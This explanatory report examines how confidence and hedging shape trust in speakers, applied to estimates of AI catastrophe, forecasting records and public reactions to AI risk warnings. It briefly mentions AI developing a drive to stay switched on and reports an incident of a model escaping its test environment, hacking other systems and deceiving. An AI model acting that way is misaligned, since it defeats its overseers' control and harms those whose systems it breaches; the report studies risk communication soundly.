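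The experiments also don't show why caveats protect trust. If an authority says there is no sign of a link but few people have had the vaccine, the later discovery of a link doesn't flatly contradict that statement. Listeners may judge the statement closer to the truth, see the authority as more honest, or just be less surprised. If accuracy is what matters to them, any caveat that leaves room for the new facts should help, but if they are rewarding honesty, a caveat that a lawyer adds to every press release might do nothing.

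Gretton and Mastroianni report that in some studies a numerical estimate made bad news easier to accept than a word such as "unlikely" did. A listener may take "unlikely" to mean that something won't happen, whereas "a 20% chance" makes clear that it could.

Gretton and others found that reminding people how COVID-19 advice had changed could lower experts' credibility, but telling them beforehand that change was to be expected and a sign of scientific progress reduced this effect. Lyons and colleagues, however, found that a change in the recommended use of antibiotics did not affect how credible people thought doctors and medical experts were.

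Both vaccine scenarios were hypothetical, and each involved one reversal. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when an authority repeatedly expresses uncertainty.

### How often confidence pays

The vaccine experiments involved claims that turned out to be wrong, but confident speakers gain when their claims hold up. Whether confidence or caution is better for a speaker's reputation therefore depends on how often the speaker is right. The ratings in the earlier studies can be used to estimate roughly how accurate a speaker must be for confidence to be the better choice.

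In Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiments, before anyone learned about the evidence, the confident witness scored 0.69 points more than the cautious one after being right and 1.43 points less after being wrong. The gain and the loss balance if the speaker is right about 67% of the time (0.67 × 0.69 ≈ 0.33 × 1.43). The same calculation with Sah and colleagues' ratings gives about 65% in their first study and 81% in the second, when the speaker's record was free to see. Someone who is right more often than this break-even rate would, on average, gain credibility by sounding sure.

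The estimate assumes that listeners average their reactions over many claims, but participants in these studies saw only one claim, or five in a row that were all correct or all incorrect. Even as a rough guide, though, it suggests that experts can be considerably overconfident and still come out ahead, for example by always claiming 95% confidence when they are right 85% of the time. The estimate also applies only to claims that listeners can check for free. In Sah and colleagues' second study, confident advisers whose record was hidden gained credibility however often they were wrong.

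## Claims of AI catastrophe that cannot yet be checked

In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people who never learned whether their adviser was right followed a confident adviser much more closely than a cautious one. People who hear warnings about AI catastrophe are in a similar position. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post on X in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI might wipe out humanity and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". People in the field call such a figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Nobody can yet check his estimate, or an estimate near zero, against an outcome.

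If the experiments on advisers and witnesses carry over to claims like these, three steps lead to a discouraging conclusion.

1. Listeners give credit to confident speakers until they learn the outcome.
2. Claims of AI catastrophe will not resolve soon, and the worst of them may never resolve in front of an audience.
3. So speakers who are sure of disaster and speakers who are sure of safety both keep credit they have not earned, while careful speakers get no reward.

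### Sounding sure about a probability

Speakers who put the risk of AI catastrophe near 0% or 100% are the surest of the outcome, so a higher estimate is not always a more confident one. Someone who says 60% is less sure what will happen than someone who says 1%.

Speakers can also be unsure of their own judgment. In Gaertig and Simmons' studies, people thought less of advisers who expressed this kind of doubt, but not of advisers who stated a probability. If the same holds for claims about AI, Hubinger does not lose trust by giving a probability, because the wording around it is firm.

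Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, was less firm in a BBC interview. He called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Listeners could take this as an admission of his own ignorance or, since he says that nobody knows, as a fact about the subject. If Kominsky and colleagues' findings about unknowable things carry over, listeners who think AI catastrophe is unknowable should respond well to Hinton's wording, and those who think an expert ought to know should respond well to Hubinger's.

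So the first step holds only in part. Listeners probably do favour speakers who sound confident, but a speaker can sound confident while stating a modest probability, so caution about the future need not reduce trust at the start. The evidence is also indirect, because most of the experiments used questions with a right answer that an adviser or witness might plausibly have known, such as a stranger's weight.

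### How little a quiet period reveals

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that many experts make predictions too vague to check. According to Harford, Tetlock's remedy is to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. If everyone is still alive at the deadline, that is not very informative either.

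Suppose one speaker puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 60%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first speaker gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 40%, so the evidence favours the first by 2.25 to 1. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would, after 74 years, be only about 69% sure of the first.

Ten years without a catastrophe would give the listener far less evidence about which speaker is right. If each speaker assumes the same chance of catastrophe every year from 2026, the yearly risk is about 0.14% for the first and 1.2% for the second. Ten safe years would then have a 98.6% chance under the first speaker's estimate and an 88.4% chance under the second's. That is a ratio of about 1.12 to 1, which would raise the listener's confidence in the first speaker from 50% to 53%. In the earlier example of the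 two stock advisers, ten resolved predictions gave a ratio of about 25 to 1.

| Estimates of catastrophe by 2100 | Ten safe years favour the lower estimate by | A safe 2100 favours the lower estimate by | A catastrophe favours the higher estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 1.01 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 10% and 60% | 1.12 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 1% and 99% | 1.9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

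Years without a disaster would strongly discredit only a speaker who had been nearly certain of one. If Hubinger had said exactly 10%, ten safe years would favour someone who said zero by only 1.1 to 1. Shorter deadlines don't change this much. The mathematician Timothy Gowers mentions a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years as a position that some circles would not call extreme (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). Five safe years would favour someone who said zero over someone who held that position by about 1.4 to 1.

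Spreading the risk evenly over the years is a simplification. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect the danger to begin once AI surpasses human abilities. If they are right, years without a catastrophe count as evidence only after that point, and the first few would provide most of the evidence that reaching 2100 safely would. A speaker who hasn't said when the danger begins can always explain a decade without catastrophe by saying the danger hasn't begun.

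The last column of the table has a further problem, since an extinction would leave nobody to give the credit. Anyone able to judge has always seen the world survive, so any updating about extinction will move them towards the lower estimate. The argument above treats the two kinds of confident speaker alike, but those who are sure of safety slowly gain an advantage as time passes. However, a listener who thinks ten years without a catastrophe refute the 60% estimate gives the sceptic far more credit than the evidence supports.

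An AI catastrophe that killed some people but not everyone would leave survivors who could judge earlier claims about the risk. Whether it settled an argument would depend on what the speakers had predicted.

### What the estimates are estimates of

Two computer scientists hold the most extreme positions on the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

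Groups of forecasters also differ widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

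The table adds figures from three later studies. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is a survey from May and June 2026, and *Prioritizing risks from AI* is a study of 272 experts.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
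| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Sceptical group of the 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group of the 22 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Experts, 2026 survey | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030, 10% if it is rapid |
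| 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale" intangible harm, within five years | Over 10% for each of 18 types of risk |

A listener who hears only "10%" can't tell which of these the speaker means. Ten per cent of the world's population is roughly 800 million people, about 800 times the million deaths that count as catastrophic in the last row. A financial loss with no deaths would also count there. Two experts may therefore seem to agree or disagree when they are estimating different events.

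Details also get lost when claims are repeated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's sentence in full, including its deadline of a decade, and then restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Anyone who remembers only the restatement will hold Hubinger to a deadline several years too early.

### How these claims differ from those in the experiments

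An estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is a personal judgment, unlike the ranges that van der Bles and colleagues tested. No agreed worst case limits it, so speakers can't offer the kind of bounded range that raised trust in the sea-level survey. Shendruk objects that a figure such as 10% still sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim with no data behind it. The worry is reasonable, but the congruence principle predicts that some listeners will instead distrust such a precise figure.

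Listeners also hear experts contradict each other, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments even doctors lost credibility when they disagreed. AI experts disagree much more than those doctors did. Field surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and tends to think we can turn off an AI that misbehaves. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

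The two clusters differ in how familiar they are with the basic concepts, as well as in how they read the evidence. Sixty-three per cent of the experts knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. Field concludes that explaining these concepts better would help. But low concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it.

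Safety researchers and industry professionals disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe, and each group's view suits its jobs. In Field's survey, safety researchers disagreed that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while industry professionals leaned towards agreeing, averaging 3.57. These averages are rough, because only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field invited took part, and only about ten participants were safety researchers.

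It is hard to judge even a single speaker's interests. Harford suggests that people often make predictions to get attention, and says that "the AI merchants certainly have it". On that reading, a warning from inside an AI company is an advertisement for how powerful its products are. But someone who says that their own employer's technology could kill everyone is also speaking against an obvious interest, as the port engineer does by admitting that the tide records are short. According to the attribution account, this should earn trust. It is also unclear whether the speaker's trustworthiness or the company's is in question. Hubinger offered the figure as a personal view, but Axios introduced its report on the statements, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), with the words "Anthropic's warning".

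### Near-term claims that did resolve

The argument from unchecked confidence would be weaker if listeners could judge speakers by their other predictions about AI, some of which can now be checked. The 2022 tournament asked its 169 participants 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

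| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 to 1 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

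Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how strongly each result favors the experts over the superforecasters. Each of the four results favors the experts at least about as strongly as a safe 2100 would favor the speaker who said 10% over the one who said 60%. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected.

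Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still doing so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. The review recommends tracking how well people do on such questions to decide how much weight to give their long-range forecasts.

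The tournament offers little support for doing that so far. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had been closer on AI but were further off on green technology. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks.

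Accuracy and risk estimates may still be related. The participants were mostly good forecasters with similar scores, so a correlation would be hard to detect, and the 38 questions also covered subjects such as bioweapons and carbon capture. Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more informative, but four questions whose results all depend on one surprise provide little evidence.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions by 421 people, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts were close on some benchmarks. For example, they expected the best AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it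 reached about $30 billion. People who expected machines to be able to do every job by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected this later.

The reason may be that a forecast of catastrophe involves more than a forecast of progress. A speaker who correctly predicted benchmark scores has shown listeners some understanding of AI capabilities. Whether people will keep control of very capable systems is a separate question, and two speakers with equally good records can answer it differently.

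Smaller disasters would be more direct evidence about the risk. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Such an event would count against anyone who had called AI harmless, but it would do little to show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters, because their forecasts are close. If it happened, the evidence would favour the superforecasters over the experts by only 1.1 to 1, and if it didn't, it would favour the experts by about 1.3 to 1. A useful test needs an event that the forecasters disagree about. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for such events by searching for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

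A public record also helps only if listeners see all of it. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well. He still had a good reputation because he advertised his successes heavily.

### Judging a figure by its evidence

Listeners can also fault a confident speaker for weak evidence, as Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants did with a witness who turned out to be right. To judge an estimate of AI catastrophe this way, a listener has to ask what evidence it is based on.

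In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor identify three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic.

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the nearest candidates, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, reveal nothing about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine.
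- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids that nobody has seen hit the Earth, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know the physics that connects the two. No comparable model exists for AI.
- **Judgment.** The forecaster offers a figure without a method and asks people to trust it because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

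Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record can't justify the figure either, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If a disaster's true risk is one in a million, the second overstates it 10,000-fold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike and roughly 100,000 would be enough, but that is still hundreds of times the number of questions in the tournament.

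Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and among people who work on AI safety, giving a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Some scoring rules can also encourage higher estimates. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so someone who is unsure has reason to choose the higher end of their range.

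They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of AI models, based on figures that nobody can justify to the people affected. They don't object to the forecasts as research, and they accept forecasts of nearer milestones because a forecaster's record on these counts as evidence.

One reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. They answer such objections by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This will not satisfy people who think the burden lies with those who impose a risk on everyone else, and no experiment on trust can settle that disagreement.

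By this analysis, if neither past cases nor theory supports an estimate, a speaker who says 99% is overconfident, and so is one who says "effectively zero". But it took two specialists a long essay to show this, while Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants only had to learn that the witness couldn't have seen the passenger's face to see that the witness's confidence was unjustified. Gowers, who is far better equipped than most listeners, says he long relied on the kind of first objection that people who have studied the subject answered years ago. After reading much more, he still doesn't know how worried to be.

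### The case for giving a number anyway

Ezra Karger, who led the research on the tournament, defends collecting such estimates in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and unemployment since the 1960s, and the surveys show how expectations change. Karger argues that if people are going to keep discussing existential risk, it is useful to record their beliefs over time too. The argument holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, because a rise in the median from 3% to 10% would still show that experts had become more worried, and researchers could ask what had changed their minds.

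Numbers also let people ask whether something is worth doing. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average, which is 0.1% of the world's population. This shows that a small reduction could justify a lot of effort. But this sort of calculation worries Narayanan and Kapoor, since the result is only as reliable as the assumed 0.1%. If the true reduction were a hundredth of that, the result would fall to about 80,000 lives, and no one can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

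A third reason is that words would hide the disagreement. "A serious risk" could mean 1% to one listener and 50% to another, and no later event could show that the speaker was wrong. But people can also interpret the same number differently. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

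These arguments are more compatible than they seem. Karger wants a record of what people believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts published with an explanation of the process and evidence. They disagree about whether anyone should act on the number itself.

### Three hidden sides of a die

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, proposes a different way to state an estimate. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes chance with ignorance, and that ignorance makes up most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe.

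Suppose you are about to roll a die and have seen only three of its six sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three reasonable questions about the roll have different answers.

- How sure can you be of a star, on the evidence? You know of one side in six, so 1/6, or about 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far is a star still possible? You can rule out only the two blank sides, which leaves 4/6, or about 67%. This is Plausibility.
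- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has one, so a fair guess is 1/3, or about 33%.

The gap between 17% and 67% comes from what you don't know about the die. If you saw every side, all three answers would be the same number.

For AI, Lohn suggests that an expert divide 100% into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, which gives 1/3 as before.

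Very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. Lohn offers the examples below to explore a study in which a concerned group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%.

| Speaker | C, N and I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have all the relevant knowledge | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Admits to knowing almost nothing | 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
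| Possible sceptic | 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Possible concerned expert | 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

The first two speakers would both say "25%", and a listener could not tell them apart. The last two state probabilities that differ 250-fold, but they see equally strong evidence that a catastrophe will happen. They disagree about how strong the evidence against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the real groups think this way, because no one asked them the questions that would show it.

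Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would help prevent unearned credit, because speakers who claim strong evidence have to say what it is, and others can examine it now. Careful speakers could also show that they had thought about what they don't know, which they can't do with a bare "25%".

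The arithmetic is harder to justify than the questions. If an expert assigned 0.15 to evidence for catastrophe, 0 to evidence against it and 0.85 to what is unknown, the formula would give a probability of 0.15 ÷ 0.15, or 100%. For someone with no evidence either way, it would give zero divided by zero. The formula works for the die because the three visible sides are representative of the hidden ones, but nobody knows whether what people have seen of AI so far is representative of the rest.

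Combining experts' estimates is also difficult because the result depends on how their uncertainty is treated. Lohn takes one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and one who is 20% certain. If the remainder represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If it represents evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4.2%, depending on the combination rule. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results. Lohn also says policymakers should be as sceptical of Belief and Plausibility as of probabilities, because all of them are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

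It is also unknown how the public would interpret belief and plausibility figures. Lohn counts it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are everyday words, but their technical meanings differ from their everyday ones. If a speaker says extinction is 99.7% plausible, meaning that they know almost nothing about whether it will happen, most listeners may think the speaker is nearly certain that it will.

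## What has been measured about audiences for AI risk warnings

No published experiment appears to have varied how certain a speaker sounds about AI catastrophe, whether with a hedge, a range or a probability. The studies below measured related things, such as how much Americans trust AI scientists and which warnings they find compelling. They give some idea of whether the results on advisers, witnesses and official statistics would hold for people warning about AI risk.

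### How Americans rate AI scientists

Most of the earlier experiments used speakers whom participants had never heard of, but people who work on AI already have a reputation. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) measured that reputation in nationally representative surveys of US adults. In February 2025, 1,716 people answered questions about AI scientists and scientists in general. In November 2023, 1,538 people had answered the same questions about climate scientists.

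The table gives some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher ratings are always more favourable, so a low rating for unintended consequences means people think the scientists' work causes them.

| What people rated | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
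| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating of AI scientists to the belief that their work has unintended consequences, the measure on which AI scientists score lowest. The figures only partly support this. The largest gap between AI scientists and scientists in general is in trustworthiness (0.59 points). AI scientists trail climate scientists by about as much on trustworthiness (0.65) as on unintended consequences (0.66). The gaps in competence are much smaller.

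Americans seem to think that AI scientists know their subject but are less inclined to trust them. Jensen found that admitting uncertainty made scientists seem more trustworthy to students. If that carried over to AI scientists, it would help them with trust, where they are weakest, but the gain was not reliable even for cancer research.

Liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Listeners may therefore be less likely to judge a warning about AI by which party it seems to help. But the survey treated AI scientists as one group, so it can't show whether people trust those who warn about AI more than those who build it.

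### Worried, but not trusting

In September 2026, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew over 110 million views on X, and Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction reached a mass audience along with it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but people outside heard a safety alarm, since almost nobody would accept that risk on a flight. If so, listeners missed the caution that the number was partly meant to express. The Axios account is a journalist's impression, not a measurement of audience reactions.

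Polls from the same month measured concern and trust separately. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have given both answers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and only 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

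Landymore concludes that most of the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". The polls show that many people agree with the leaders, but not that the leaders persuaded them. People may worry because of films, news stories or their own use of chatbots. The warnings may even contribute to the distrust. A company head who says that AI could kill everyone, and then builds more of it, may seem honest about the danger but careless about the public's interests. Neither poll measured perceived honesty and goodwill separately.

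### Warnings in randomised experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether warnings about AI change beliefs, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

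The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that rise could be due to chance once the number of tests is taken into account. In every group, people still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

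Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but tried to keep their style the same by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. This probably also evened out differences in how certain the headlines sounded.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of texts about AI, but not how certain the texts sounded. They gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, described in human terms, such as "how they think", in some versions and in mechanical terms in others. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI.

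Another 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and their views shifted substantially. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change opinions. The articles included the claim that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The articles evidently alarmed readers despite this hedge, but no one read a version without "may", so the effect of the word is unknown.

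Experts may be harder to persuade. Field randomly assigned the 111 AI experts in the survey to one of four readings and found no significant change in their beliefs. The readings included a summary of the case for concern by leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario set in the near future, and a news article that did not mention existential risk. With fewer than 30 experts per reading, the study could have detected only a large effect. The readings also differed in author, subject and style, so even a clear difference would not have shown what caused it.

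A master's student at Oxford compared the effects of fear-based and hope-based messages on 1,200 Americans and reported the results in a forum post, *is fear productive when communicating ai x risk study*. How much risk people saw depended mainly on how afraid the message made them and how credible they found it. Hedging might change credibility, but this study varied only the emotion the messages appealed to.

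### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The title is unhedged, and Soares is the closest the field has to a confident speaker. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments.

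*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven bands, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same band both times.

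| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved up most, and no self-described expert moved up. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance. Experts had probably heard the arguments before, so they had less reason to change their minds. The researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whom the talk had just persuaded might have underestimated how much they had known before it, which would exaggerate the pattern.

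The audience had chosen to come, and half of them already put the risk at around 50% or higher before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Even the newcomers were willing to spend an evening on a book that predicts everyone's death, so their reaction doesn't show how people who would never attend such a talk would respond. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys. Forty answered only the first, and if many of them left early because they were unconvinced, the true change was smaller than the measured one.

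There was also no control group, so the talk may not have caused the whole rise. People may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the danger explained for an hour, or may have answered differently because they had thought about the question for longer. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure. Soares both co-wrote the study and gave the talk, though the survey was anonymous.

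The only confidence measured at the event was listeners' confidence in their own estimates. On a 5-point scale, it rose by 0.30 on average and by 0.80 among people who had known only a little beforehand. The confidence heuristic predicts that a confident speaker would make newcomers more confident, but any clear explanation of an unfamiliar subject would do the same. Telling these effects apart would require a second audience to hear the same arguments from a speaker who sounded unsure of them.

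### Tests by organisations that want to persuade

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The aim was to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition.

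Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. To explain the results, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They did not test these explanations.

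People picked the best and worst of four messages, which only ranks the messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Each theme's score also depends on just three messages. One message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental-health theme, and a badly written message could have done the same to existential risk. The ranking also doesn't show whether people disbelieved the warnings or believed them and saw no point in signing a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranked AI low among important problems.

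They also suspect that most people would dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The book with that title won people over at Harvard, but the two results hardly conflict, because the Harvard audience had chosen to hear an hour of argument, while the survey respondents saw a short message alongside competing ones.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script in favour of safety rules for AI. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, with one round in late July 2026 and another in August.

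The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people no longer saw warnings about future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

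This agrees with the witness experiments, in which people judged a confident claim by the evidence behind it. It also suggests that listeners do not automatically trust a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests, at least when the speaker is a company head. But Engagious does not report the number of participants or any scores, and the August script differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising.

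A vivid example can also persuade people more than it should, because they tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). The incident shows that a model can escape and deceive, which is part of what the warnings predict, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could kill everyone.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

AI Impacts' informal study *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closest to testing a stated probability. About 570 Americans took part in four polls, 500 of them in the largest. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the largest poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

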